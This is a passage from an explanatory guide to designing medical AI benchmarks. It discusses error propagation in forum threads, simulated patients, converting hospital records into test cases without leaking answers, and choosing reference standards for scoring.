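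Errors would also cluster if some threads were harder than others. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 threads with two questions each, 750 are easy and 250 are hard. A model has a 2% chance of getting each question wrong in the easy threads and a 40% chance in the hard ones. Within a thread, the first answer has no effect on the second.

| Threads | Number | First answer wrong | Both wrong | First right, second wrong |
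|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 750 | 15 | 0.3 | 14.7 |
| Hard | 250 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 115 | 40.3 | 74.7 |

This model gets the next question wrong after 40.3 of its 115 wrong answers, an error propagation rate of 35%. After a right answer, it gets the next question wrong in 74.7 of 885 cases, or 8.4%. The first rate is about 4.2 times the second, even though no error caused another. GPT-4o's actual figures were 35.1%, 8.3% and 4.2. The close match is partly luck, and the example leaves out partly correct answers, which made up 70% of GPT-4o's answers. Still, it shows that a high error propagation rate isn't enough to establish a cascade.

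### Whether follow-up questions are harder

Munnangi and Savage tested the cascade idea more directly by giving the models the 710 follow-up questions again, with the doctors' earlier replies in place of the models' own. This also removes the mismatch, because each of the poster's messages now follows the reply that prompted it. Each thread in effect becomes a series of cuts at decision points.

Three of the five models did worse, although scores should have recovered if the models' own mistakes had caused most of the drop. On the third question, GPT-5 lost another 9.0 points, GPT-4o 4.8 and Llama 4.4. Claude Haiku gained about 3.6 points, which suggests that its earlier answers had been misleading it slightly, but it still scored more than 20 points lower than on first questions. Gemini gained about 3 points, but its overall change on follow-up questions could easily be due to chance.

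Munnangi and Savage conclude that follow-up questions are simply harder, and they calculate how much of each model's drop this explains. GPT-5 scored 75.2 on first questions and 50.0 on third questions after the doctors' replies, a difference of 25.2 points. They divide this by its original drop of 16.2 points and get 156%. A share above 100% suggests that the calculation doesn't split the drop into causes. It attributes to difficulty any drop that remains with the doctors' replies in place, which would include any drop caused by scoring that is less fair to later answers.

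There is some reason to suspect this tendency. The forum doctors' answers averaged 62 words, while the models' averages ranged from 227 to 386. To get full marks, a model must match the doctor on the explanation, next steps, safety warnings and urgency, and include any important information that the doctor volunteered. A doctor typing a quick reply may mention one of several sensible next steps, and a model that chooses a different one can lose half the marks. MedRealMM's doctors also scored about 10 points higher when they had plenty of time, so quick replies seem to leave things out.

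Short replies could make the scoring unfair on first questions too, so they don't explain the drop by themselves. The judge's published instructions have spaces for the patient's current question, the doctor's answer and the model's answer, but none for the earlier conversation. This flaw should affect only follow-ups. Suppose a woman with a rash on her forehead writes, "That makes sense, thank you," and the doctor adds that she should go to hospital if it spreads towards her eye. A model that had already given this warning in its first answer might now just wish her well. Without the earlier conversation, the judge would treat the safety warning as missing.

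A model that says everything at once would then score well on the first question and lose marks later, much as GPT-5 and Claude Haiku did. But this explanation also has a problem, because replacing a model's long replies with the doctors' short ones should have left it more to say and raised its score, but three models scored lower. Perhaps the terse conversation led them to write terse answers, though Munnangi and Savage don't report answer lengths for that experiment. They suggest that a model's own earlier answers give it something useful to build on.

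MedRealMM offers a partial comparison because its models also read a conversation conducted by a human doctor, but its judge is given the earlier messages and uses physician-revised rubrics. Zhou and colleagues found that scores stayed broadly stable as conversations got longer, which suggests that scores needn't fall on later questions when the judging is better. However, their software selects demanding moments from both short and long chats, so scores on ordinary follow-up questions might not be as stable.

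The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models' own earlier errors weren't the main cause of the drop. It doesn't show how much of the drop comes from harder questions and how much from the scoring. The same uncertainty applies to the finding that, for 47.4% of the questions, none of the five models gave a fully correct answer. Either those questions were too hard for all five, or the forum doctors' answers contained details that nobody else would have thought to include.

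To test whether the models are unusually bad at follow-ups, other doctors could answer a sample of first and third questions with the whole thread in front of them, and the same judge could score their answers. If the doctors' scores also fell by about 15 points, the models would not be unusually bad. To check whether the judge had been too harsh, a panel that had read the whole thread could then grade some of the models' answers without seeing the forum doctor's reply. Munnangi and Savage recommend checking the judge against physicians. Their experiment cost about $20 for the five models' answers and $31 for the judging, so even a small panel would probably become the main expense.

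### Simulated patients who withhold information

The builder of a simulated patient has to decide what the patient knows, what they are willing to reveal and how they talk. Real patient conversations and health records can supply some of these details.

*MedConceal* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2026) turned r/AskDocs threads into 300 simulated patients who are each slow to mention a concern, such as a fear, a mistaken belief about a drug, trouble understanding advice, or worry about the cost. The clinician, human or AI, sees a short chart but not the concern.

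To decide when the patient opens up, a language model scores each of the clinician's messages on ten features, such as how well it responds to emotion and whether it gives the patient room to speak. A formula turns these scores, along with any overlap between the clinician's words and the concern, into a probability *p* that this message would bring the concern out. The software then updates a running measure of evidence:

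new evidence = α × old evidence + (1 − α) × *p*

With invented values of α = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8, three good messages in a row raise the evidence from 0 to 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.7. If the threshold is 0.65, the patient discloses the concern after the third message. The patient can also disclose it if the evidence stays above a lower threshold for several messages. A clinician can't speed this up by listing the benchmark's categories of concern, because the software ignores messages that do this.

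Han and colleagues recruited 159 clinicians online to talk to the simulated patients. The clinicians brought out 55.8% of the concerns in conversations averaging about eight turns. Limited to eight turns, Claude Sonnet 4.5 brought out 52.2% and GPT-5.2 only 24.7%. In its written findings, GPT-5.2 often correctly named concerns that the patient had never disclosed, so it was guessing from the chart and the general direction of the conversation.

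In another task, the clinician had to address the patient's main concern and guide them towards a suitable plan. The humans succeeded in 42.7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 29.3% and GPT-5.2 in 7.7%. Doctor-R1, a model trained for medical interviewing, succeeded in 15.0% of cases with eight turns and in 42.7% with up to 20, the same rate as the humans.

Doctor-R1 and the humans often succeeded with different patients. In the 65 cases where only the human succeeded, 89.4% of Doctor-R1's turns gave reassurance or instructions and 0.8% asked about concerns. One of these patients had injured a knee and lived on a remote island. The human clinician asked about cost and travel and suggested a remote appointment. Doctor-R1 recommended an orthopaedic evaluation from the start, and the patient's difficulty getting there never came up.

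A single cut or a replay couldn't have revealed this behaviour. But the numbers depend heavily on the simulator's rules. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model, brought out 43.1% of the concerns in eight turns and 93.4% when it could continue for up to 20, so the ranking changes with the turn limit. Han and colleagues also inferred the concerns from what people had posted and didn't confirm them with the posters. Human reviewers agreed substantially with the software's judgements of the clinicians' messages, which supports the scoring but doesn't show that a frightened person would reveal a concern at the same point.

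*MedConsultBench* draws stricter rules from real online consultations. Its software groups the doctors' questions into 100 types, such as when a symptom began or what medicines the patient takes. For each question a model asks, the simulated patient finds the nearest type and reveals only the facts that belong to it. If the question fits none of the types, the patient deflects it. These rules are the same for every model and prevent the patient from accidentally giving away the diagnosis. However, a model gets no information from a clever question that fits none of the types.

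### Simulated patients built from hospital records

Hospital records can give a simulated patient a detailed medical history. *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) built its simulated patients from the records of 437 patients in MIMIC-III. Twelve models each interviewed the simulated patients one question at a time, then summarised the case, gave a diagnosis and proposed treatment. An AI evaluator scored the models out of 5 on eight dimensions and deducted points for specific failures.

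The models conducted the interviews smoothly, scoring 4.43 to 4.99 for their questioning. They did much worse at covering the necessary information (2.08 to 3.02) and at handling unclear answers (2.57 to 3.32). GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 3.76, and almost never repeated a question, yet it failed to ask properly about past illnesses in 92.8% of cases.

Niu and colleagues also looked at 190 encounters in which the conversation had produced enough information for a diagnosis. Diagnostic scores for these encounters were only 0.15 to 0.28 points higher than across all cases. Failing to ask for enough information seems to explain part of the models' trouble with diagnosis, but probably not most of it.

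Nearly every model failed to follow up an uncertain answer in about 90% of cases or more. This may be a real weakness, but such uniform failure across so many different models is also a reason to check the test. A simulated patient built from a chart can't provide information that the chart leaves out. If the chart doesn't include when a pain began, the simulated patient may have to answer "I'm not sure", and asking again is unlikely to help. A real patient might remember if the doctor asked whether the pain began before or after the holidays.

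A chart also contains little information about how a patient talks. Rashidian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents for Conversational Patient Triage*, likewise took their simulated patients' illnesses from real health records. *PatientSim* (2025) adds a persona to each clinical profile, because emotional state and language skills affect how a consultation goes. *PatientSim* does not settle how closely such personas resemble the people who use these services.

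### Simulated patients modelled on real chats

The best evidence of how people write to a chatbot is their real chats with one. *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot. It found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion, whereas developers often test chatbots on simulated patients who are cooperative and articulate.

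Their own simulator separately controls the medical facts and the patient's emotional state, conversational strategy and writing style. It can therefore give the same illness to a calm patient who writes in full sentences or an anxious one who sends fragments. They used five such personas to test how well four models judged urgency in 1,164 clinician-graded cases. The patient's communication style could significantly change a model's advice on how urgently to seek care.

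The best reason to use simulation is probably that it can vary a patient's writing style while keeping the illness the same. Each real patient wrote in only one style, so a log can't show what the model would have advised if the same person had written differently. If the model advises articulate and inarticulate patients differently in real logs, the reason might be that they have different illnesses.

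Matos and colleagues also asked 15 people to tell simulated conversations from real ones, and they were right 55% of the time. If half the conversations were real, guessing would have given 50%. The result shows that the transcripts look convincing, but not that the simulated patient responds as a real one would. A simulated patient could sound natural while remembering dates too well or accepting advice too easily.

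Experts also find realism hard to judge. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared replies from two versions of a simulated patient in 41 dialogues. They preferred the new version in 46.3% of cases and the old one in 24.4%, but their overall agreement was 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.48 in cases where they gave a definite preference and felt confident in the subject.

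*SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots in South Africa and India using simulated conversations. Local experts who ran the chatbots and knew their users compared these conversations with samples of real ones, and asked for changes over several rounds until they found them representative enough. For an Indian service that screens people for lung disease, the personas wrote in Hindi, in Punjabi, in a mixture of Hindi and English, or in Hindi spelled with Roman letters and containing some Marathi words. A developer who had never seen the service's logs would be unlikely to think of including that last way of writing.

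Builders with real transcripts could run a more demanding check by asking a simulated version of the same patient the doctor's original questions and comparing its answers with what the patient wrote. They would need to keep the real answers out of the simulator's profile where possible, or it could repeat them. The comparison would show whether the simulated patient reveals too much, forgets too little or sounds less worried than the real one, at least for the questions the doctor asked.

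### Matching the design to the question

For the urgent care chatbot discussed earlier, the team most needs to know whether it recognises an emergency from what the patient has already said. Cutting the conversations at decision points suits this best, because the real messages stay intact and the team doesn't have to guess how anyone would respond. Some cuts should come right after the patient's first message, before a doctor has asked the useful questions. The team should keep ordinary moments as well as difficult ones, to see whether the chatbot sends people to hospital unnecessarily.

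To find out whether the chatbot interviews people well, the team needs a simulated patient, ideally based on the service's own chats and checked against them. The team should also use simulation to test whether the chatbot gives worse advice to people who write poorly or play down their symptoms. It should base the turn limit on real use, since a patient with chest pain won't answer 20 questions. It should confirm important findings with human actors or a supervised trial, because those findings could be artifacts of the simulator's rules.

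Replay is most useful for messages that the patient would probably have sent whatever the reply, such as "I've now got a fever too" or "I forgot to say I'm pregnant". It can show with little effort whether the chatbot notices the new fact and changes its advice. Before running it, the team should read each follow-up message and mark those that depend on the doctor's reply, such as "Yes, ramipril, about a month ago." They can leave those out or report them separately. If most messages in a thread depend on what the doctor said, the team should cut the thread at a decision point instead of replaying it.

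## Turning health records into test cases

A chat can be cut just before the doctor's reply, but a hospital record has no such obvious place to cut because it mostly contains what staff measured and wrote down over days or years. Tables hold the test results, vital signs, prescriptions, orders and the diagnosis codes hospitals use for billing. The rest is free text, such as the doctor's note on the patient's arrival, daily progress notes, scan reports and the discharge summary.

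Software can search the tables in a health record more easily than the written notes, but the tables leave out a lot. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer et al., 2026) converted 300,720 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV into new tables. It found at least one allergy in the summaries for 169,595 hospital stays, while the billing codes mentioned allergies for only 2,211. A benchmark builder who tested drug safety using the codes alone would miss nearly all of these allergies.

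Builders turn records into tests in three main ways. They ask the model questions whose answers are in the record, replay a doctor's decision step by step, or give the model a task in a working copy of the record system.

### Questions about the record

The questions in BRIE, the benchmark from Cahoon and colleagues, cover what a doctor admitting a patient to hospital might want to know from earlier notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, wrote them in two stages.

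The model first read every note that came before the admission note and listed the facts with their dates, such as a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes on 13 September 2021. It converted phrases like "last week" into dates and merged repeated facts, which left about a third of the original text. From this list and the admission note, it then wrote questions and answers, along with the facts that supported each answer. The model used the admission note to judge which parts of the history mattered that day, but the answers could draw only on the earlier facts. It drafted 15 questions per patient and kept 10.

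Fifteen physicians then checked the results against the full charts, two per question. Another four checked alternative answers to a sample of questions. Of the 675 questions with complete reviews, the physicians judged 83.7% clinically relevant and 73.3% naturally phrased, and they found 92.0% of the answers consistent with the chart. Cahoon and colleagues dropped the weaker questions and kept 508, of which 276 need evidence from a single source and 232 from several.

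The main measure is fact recall, the share of the reference answer's facts that appear in the model's answer. The typical reference answer has five facts, so a model that includes four of them scores 80%. When models received as many recent notes as they could take in, their recall was about 12 points lower on questions that needed several sources. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to describe the pancreatitis history of a patient with stomach pain. It included the alcohol-related episodes of December 2020 and May 2022 but left out two later admissions, in June and August 2022, when the patient's levels of lipase (a pancreatic enzyme) were normal. A doctor relying on that answer might suspect pancreatitis too readily.

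The physicians' review was meant to happen only once. After the generator was approved, Cahoon and colleagues ran it on admissions from 2026 and produced 1,000 new questions that no physician reviewed. One model, Qwen 3.5 27B, averaged 70% recall on these and 73% on the original 508, so the two sets seem about equally hard.

Equal difficulty doesn't show equal quality, though. The team dropped 167 of the original 675 questions (25%) based on the physicians' review, and a similar share of an unreviewed set would probably fail. Physicians could check this with little effort by reading 100 questions from each new version. The generator also can't produce questions about facts that Gemini left off its list.

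### Decisions replayed in stages

A doctor seeing a new patient has to decide what to examine and which tests to order before reaching a diagnosis. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, a 2024 study by Hager and colleagues, recreated this process using the records of 2,400 MIMIC-IV patients who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). The model received the history of the patient's illness, then requested examinations, blood tests and scans, and the software returned the results from the record. When it was ready, the model gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

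The models tested were Llama 2 and models based on it, because the rules on MIMIC data excluded the leading online models. On 80 cases with all the information provided at once, they trailed four hospital doctors by 16 to 25 points. Across the full set, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy fell from 58.8% with everything provided to 45.5% when it had to request the information it needed. Given a blood test result and its normal range, it recognised only 26.5% of the low values as low.

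These findings are now out of date. In November 2026, Schwethelm, Hager and colleagues reported results for newer models on the same kind of test, with all the information provided. Accuracy ranged from 82.0% for Qwen3.5 2B, which can run on an ordinary laptop, to 90.4% for Qwen3.6 35B. The doctors in 2024 averaged between 87.5% and 92.5%, depending on the country. They saw only 80 of the cases, so the comparison is rough, but most of the gap between models and doctors seems to have closed.

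Schwethelm and colleagues also built a larger staged test, with 10,000 cases and 19 possible diagnoses, including heart attack, pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). The model has to make specific requests, such as for an examination of the abdomen or a particular blood test. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 87.9%. Qwen3.5 2B scored only 51.3%, which suggests that deciding what to ask for is harder for a small model than interpreting results it is given.

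Two features make this test easier than clinical practice. The model sees the list of 19 diagnoses, whereas a patient with chest pain may have something that isn't on any list. The builders also selected cases with enough recorded evidence to support the diagnosis, so puzzling cases are probably missing.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the model investigated the patient properly. With more time to reason, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite became slightly more accurate overall, but it obtained every recommended type of blood test in only 47.1% of pancreatitis cases, down from 78.7%. Builders who care about safe habits need to score the model's requests as well as its diagnosis.

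Other groups have built on the staged approach. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) presented an agent called MIRA in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*. In an announcement from TU Dresden (2026), the head of the university's hospital credited MIRA with high diagnostic accuracy in real patient cases.

### Tasks in a working record system

Besides diagnosing patients, doctors place orders, prescribe drugs and write notes. PhysicianBench, from Liu and colleagues, tests whether a model can do these tasks in a health record system.

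The team began with 185 e-consults from Stanford and kept cases that needed at least two steps of reasoning and several kinds of data, ending with 100 tasks. A language model helped draft each task's instructions, summary of the correct solution and scoring checks from the specialist's original answer.

The patient's record then went into a small server that uses FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a widely used standard for exchanging health data. FHIR divides a record into standard types of entry, such as "Observation" for a blood test result, "MedicationRequest" for a prescription, and "ServiceRequest" for a referral or a scan order. The model can search for existing entries and create new ones, much as a doctor's software would. Every attempt starts with a fresh copy of the server, so nothing carries over from earlier ones.

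Besides shifting dates and changing demographic details, the team made small random changes to test results, keeping them within normal or clinically expected limits. It also randomly deleted some diagnoses and drugs and inserted irrelevant ones, so that nobody could guess the topic from the record's appearance alone. A language model on Stanford's own secure system rewrote the notes in a different style. The tasks therefore remain clinically similar to real cases, but a given blood result or sentence may not be the original.

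Because such changes can break a task, eleven physicians checked every task for clarity, sound reasoning, safety and agreement with the altered record. An AI agent turned their comments into proposed edits, and the physicians approved or rejected each one. Tasks needed at least two rounds of review on average. Most of the reviewers were general internists, while the tasks cover 21 specialties. They checked that each task matched the specialist's answer, so a mistake by the specialist could survive the review.

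In one task, the model acts as a hormone specialist. A 69-year-old woman whose body makes too little cortisol has written that she is tired and her blood pressure is unstable. The model has to find the cause of her condition, judge whether her hormone dose is right, and save a plan. Her condition is secondary, meaning that her adrenal glands work but don't receive the right signal. Claude Opus 4.6 searched the record thoroughly, but it misread one blood result as evidence of the primary form and recommended a drug that isn't indicated for her and could raise her blood pressure. It also wrote that she needed an urgent cardiology referral but never placed one. The scoring software detected this by checking the record system, whereas someone reading only the plan might have given credit for the referral.

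The 100 tasks have 670 such checkpoints, an average of 6.7 each, which cover finding data, reasoning, taking action and writing notes. Depending on the checkpoint, a program inspects the record, a language model marks the text, or the two work together. A task counts as solved only if the model passes every checkpoint, so a model that passed each one 89% of the time, independently, would solve only about 46% of tasks.

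That is roughly what the best model achieved in May 2026. The table shows five of the 12 models tested.

| Model | Solved on one attempt | Solved on all three attempts | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% ± 1.2 | 28% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% ± 2.3 | 18% | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% ± 2.5 | 18% | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% ± 1.5 | 13% | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% ± 2.9 | 6% | 35 |

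About half of all failed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning. In a closer comparison of the top two models, Liu and colleagues found that outright wrong conclusions were rare. More often, the answer was broadly right but left out a dose, a follow-up test or a safety warning.

The "± 1.2" is easy to misread. It describes how much GPT-5.5's score varied between three runs on the same 100 tasks. Runs that solved 45, 47 and 47 tasks would give exactly this average and spread. It doesn't show how much the score might change with a different 100 tasks of the same kind. For a single run, the usual formula gives:

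1.96 × √(0.463 × 0.537 ÷ 100) = 0.098

The uncertainty is therefore about 10 points either way, and averaging three runs reduces it only a little. The 2.4-point gap between the two Claude models is much too small to rank them. GPT-5.5's 14.6-point lead is more convincing, particularly because both models attempted the same tasks. Scores for single specialties mean very little, since oncology and rheumatology have one task each.

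### Where the answer leaks

A record usually contains the outcome of the decision that the builder wants to test, often in several places. A model that finds the outcome will seem better at diagnosis than it is. To prevent this, the builder sets a time cut and hides everything after it from the model, except what the test deliberately reveals.

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with upper abdominal pain and turns out to have acute pancreatitis. To test whether a model would suspect this and order the right tests, the builder cuts the record off at 14:54, one minute before the doctor ordered a blood test.

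| Time | Entry in the record | What the builder should do |
|---|---|---|
| Three years earlier | Ultrasound showing gallstones | Show it |
| Monday, 14:10 | Nurse's note: pain since lunch, vomiting | Show it |
| 14:50 | Doctor's note: history, examination, "probably pancreatitis" | Show the history and examination, remove the opinion |
| 14:55 | Order for lipase, a blood test for pancreatitis | Hide it |
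| 15:40 | Lipase result, far above normal | Give it only if the model asks for the test |
| 17:30 | CT report: findings, then "acute pancreatitis" | Give the findings if the model asks for a scan, but not the conclusion |
| Tuesday | Progress note: "pancreatitis, day 2" | Hide it |
| Friday | Discharge summary | Hide it |
| After discharge | Billing code for acute pancreatitis, filed under Monday's admission | Hide it |

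The lipase order shows what the doctor suspected, even though it contains no diagnosis. Software that filters by admission date can wrongly include the billing code, because the code belongs to an admission that began on Monday even though staff added it much later. In MIMIC-IV, diagnosis codes often have no reliable time within the stay. The safest course is to exclude whole types of entries that lack a reliable time, whatever date they appear under.

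An entry may include information added after its recorded time. The doctor may have started the 14:50 note before the scan and finished it at 19:00, after reading the result. The builder should go by when the information became available, and leave out the note if no earlier version exists.

Where to cut the record depends on what the case is meant to test. To test whether a model can interpret the results, the builder would move the cut to just after 15:40 and show the lipase value. To test treatment, the builder would cut after the diagnosis but before the first treatment order. One hospital stay can supply all three cases. For an e-consult, the builder should cut just before the specialist's answer, and also has to remove any tests that the primary care doctor ordered on the specialist's advice and any later note where that doctor pasted the reply.

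Hager and colleagues took several precautions to avoid giving away the diagnosis. They dropped patients whose history already named the disease, most of whom had come from another hospital with a diagnosis. They used only the "findings" part of scan reports, because the conclusions often contained the answer, and replaced any remaining mention of the diagnosis with underscores. When a patient had the same blood test several times, they kept only the first result. This helps, but the first result isn't always early, since a doctor may not order a test until day four.

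The findings can still come close to giving the answer. Of the 957 radiology reports for appendicitis, 83% directly described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. These reports are fair evidence, because a real doctor would read them too, but a model that relies on them is partly repeating a radiologist's judgement.

Discharge summaries are a harder problem, because builders who use MIMIC-IV often have to take even the early history from them. Schwethelm and colleagues removed examinations from the day of discharge and sections that interpreted the results. They warn that summaries may still leave out distracting observations, alternative diagnoses and the doctors' uncertainty. A summary written on Friday might mention that the woman's pain spread to her back, a classic sign of pancreatitis, but omit the chest tightness that worried everyone on Monday. *Learning to Make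 Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance*, which tested early chatbots on 15 cases from the older MIMIC-III, acknowledges that summaries may make the diagnosis obvious even after cleaning.

Answers can also leak through how files are arranged, for example if a folder is named after the disease. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026) reused Hager's cases and removed diagnosis fields and any metadata that contained the label. It also kept the entries separate and in their original order so that the formatting wouldn't reveal the answer.

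A simple way to check whether other details in a case reveal the diagnosis is to run a capable model on the case with the decisive evidence removed. If the model still names pancreatitis for the 58-year-old woman after the builder has deleted mentions of her pain, blood tests and scan, something else in the file is revealing the diagnosis.

### Missing tests, copied text and care given elsewhere

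In a replayed case, a model may order a test that the patient never had. No real result exists, so the software usually rejects the request. In the newer staged benchmark, it returns a message that the laboratory can't perform the test for this patient.

The refusal gives the model a clue about the diagnosis. If the woman with abdominal pain has a lipase result but no troponin, a blood test for heart damage, her doctors probably weren't worried about her heart. A model can learn this by asking for both tests. The problem gets worse if the builder selects cases by the tests they contain. If every heart attack case must include an electrocardiogram and other cases need not, a case that has one is more likely to be a heart attack.

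To measure this, the builder can give a model the list of available tests for each patient, without the results, and ask for the diagnosis. In the set of 10,000 cases, always naming one of the most common conditions would be right about 7% of the time. A score far above that would mean that the pattern of tests gives away part of the answer. The builder could then keep only patients who had the same basic set of tests. Inventing normal results for the missing tests would also hide the pattern, but some would be false.

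Hager and colleagues excluded patients without a recorded physical examination, blood tests or abdominal imaging. This makes each case solvable, but it also removes patients whose doctors made the diagnosis with very little information and patients whose records were poorly kept.

Copied text causes a different kind of error. Suppose a clinic note from three years ago says a patient has gallstones and is waiting for surgery. Staff copy the sentence into six later notes. Last year she had her gallbladder removed at another hospital, and nobody updated the chart. A model that counts mentions would assign a high probability to her still having gallstones, and a question generator that relies on the newest mention would make the same error.

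BRIE handles the repetition by merging facts that describe the same event. When Cahoon and colleagues measured how far back a model had to search for an answer, they counted from the most recent mention of each fact, since a model could find it there. Otherwise a diagnosis from 2015 would seem far back even if last month's note repeated it. For 63 questions, at least one fact was still more than 180,000 tokens back, or several hundred pages. Merging can't correct a fact that was already out of date when someone copied it, so builders should record the dates of both the original and latest entries and have a clinician review cases where they are years apart.

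Care given elsewhere is harder to handle because nothing in the chart shows that it's missing. The best a builder can do is ask about the record rather than the patient. A model can't safely answer "Has she had her gallbladder removed?" from this record, but it can answer "Does this hospital's record mention gallbladder surgery?" The correct reply is that it doesn't, which is different from saying that she never had the operation. The scoring should reward a model that makes this distinction.

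### Records turned into invented conversations

Some builders combine the detail of a hospital record with the back-and-forth of a conversation by having a language model write the conversation. PhysAssistBench, introduced in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, tests models as a doctor's assistant. It has 324 sessions in English and Chinese based on MIMIC-IV patients, each with four requests from a doctor. A session might begin with a simple question about why the patient came in and end with an order for a drug. The model can search the patient's record, which the builders froze at a set time, or question a simulated patient.

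Writing the patient's replies in advance makes the scores repeatable, but it also means a tactful question can't draw out more than a blunt one. The time cutoff has to apply to these replies too. If the model that wrote them had access to the discharge summary, the patient's description of symptoms could reflect information that only became known later.

One physician read a quarter of the sessions and found 95% of them clinically plausible, and the team regenerated the rest. Eight annotators with backgrounds in AI and language research checked the details of every session. They and the physician rated all the sessions for realism, and the average was 4.37 out of 5. The lowest-rated session lost marks because the doctor's question read like a textbook.

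Doctors often leave things unsaid, so the benchmark includes requests that make sense only in context, with phrases such as "given all this". Eight models scored about 5 points lower on these requests than on the same requests spelled out. Claude Opus 4.7 did best over whole sessions, scoring at least 60% on all four requests in 23.5% of the English sessions.

*MedLoCoMo* (2026) tests memory over a much longer period. It covers 100 MIMIC-IV patients with an average of almost 30 hospital stays each. For every stay, a language model turned the discharge summary, scan reports and diagnosis codes into a conversation between a doctor and the patient. Each patient's conversations total about 1,670 turns on average. Some questions can't be answered from the conversations, and the correct response is to say so. On the answerable questions, GPT-5.1 got 88.4% right when the evidence came from a single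 stay, but only 39.9% when it came from several.

People checked about 50 of the conversations and 300 of the questions and found no faults. This small sample does not rule out faults in up to about 6% of the nearly 3,000 conversations. Because the model that wrote the conversations had access to the final diagnosis, the set is suitable for testing memory but not diagnosis.

| Part of the test | PhysAssistBench | MedLoCoMo |
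|---|---|---|
| Test results, drugs and diagnoses | Real entries that the model can search | Real facts, retold in dialogue |
| Order of events | Real, up to the time cut | Real from one stay to the next, partly assigned within a stay |
| What the patient says | Invented from the record | Invented from the record |
| What the doctor says | Invented | Invented from the record |
| Questions and answers | Written by a model, corrected by annotators | Written by a model, checked in a sample |

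On PhysAssistBench, models scored 26.4 points lower on average when they had to interview the patient than when they only had to use the record. The team concludes that talking to patients is a separate weakness. This may well be right, but the records are real while a language model made up the interviews, so the gap could partly reflect how that model wrote the replies and the scoring criteria.

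## Deciding what counts as a good answer

The builder has to choose a reference standard before anyone can score an answer. The same answer can score well against one of the five main candidates and badly against another.

| Reference standard | Typical error |
|---|---|
| The treating clinician's reply | Omits sensible advice because the clinician was in a hurry, and makes one acceptable choice look like the only one |
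| The charted diagnosis or plan | Contains only what staff wrote down, which may be vague or incomplete |
| The later outcome | Counts good decisions as wrong after bad luck, and bad ones as right after good luck |
| A fresh expert panel | Turns a real disagreement into a single verdict |
| A case-specific rubric | Gives no points or penalties for advice that its writers didn't foresee |

### What clinicians wrote at the time

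The clinician's reply is already in the log, so it takes no extra work to collect, and it comes from someone who was responsible for the patient. But when a benchmark uses a single reply as its standard, as ThReadMed-QA does with forum doctors' answers, anything the doctor left out is also missing from the standard.

A chart is often based on more information, since staff may have written it after seeing test results, but it can still be unclear about what the builder wants to test. In *CareTransition-Audit*, Dasula, Desikan and colleagues (2026) had a clinician answer 46 questions about each of 50 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, such as whether the summary explained when to restart a drug that the hospital had stopped. The clinician could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unclear", or "N/A" if a question didn't apply.

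The clinician chose "Unclear" for 38 of the 2,300 answers. Eleven of these were about how well the patient had been managing before admission, and four were about restarting drugs. The models usually answered "Yes" or "No" to these items. Gemini 3 Flash answered "Yes" 20 times and "No" 17 times, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Yes" 15 times and "No" 20 times.

Dasula and colleagues conclude that the two models systematically disagreed on these items, which would support the clinician's view that the text is ambiguous. But the totals don't establish this, because the models could have agreed on as many as 33 of the 38. With only one clinician, we also can't tell whether a second would have picked the same items. Still, a builder who allowed only "Yes" and "No" would have forced the clinician to guess, and then graded models against that guess. It is safer to keep "Unclear" as a possible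 correct answer, or to leave those items out.

When a chart doesn't mention care, that is also only weak evidence that the patient didn't receive it. Dasula and colleagues treat missing information as a gap in the documentation and don't assume that the patient went without care.

### What happened to the patient

The patient's later outcome is a poor standard for marking a single decision, even though it looks like the most objective one. Suppose 100 people write to a clinic with chest pain, and each has a 5% chance of a heart attack. Sending all of them to hospital is good advice, but graders who judged it by outcome would mark it wrong for about 95 of them.

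A patient's care also affects the outcome. If a doctor spots an infection early and treats it, the record shows that the patient recovered, and a model that dismissed the symptoms could seem right. McKinney and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in clinical trials, where an endpoint such as mortality matters more than most but is harder to attribute to the AI.

Outcomes are more useful for finding cases where the other standards may be wrong. If a patient went to hospital the day after an online doctor advised rest, a panel should look at that advice again. The panel should give its opinion before learning about the admission, because knowing about it will make the advice look worse.

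### How often doctors disagree

A new panel can correct a hurried reply, but its members often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer met a particular criterion. Usually two physicians judged the same answer, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Most of the variation in verdicts, 81.8%, came from the particular case and how a particular doctor read it. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and differences in how strict or lenient the physicians were explained only 2.4%. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones.

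Some of this disagreement may be avoidable. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Choosing cases with enough context might therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, since missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained about 3% of the total variation. Like LiveMedBench's Validator, this selection would also remove cases in which the right reply is to ask for more information.

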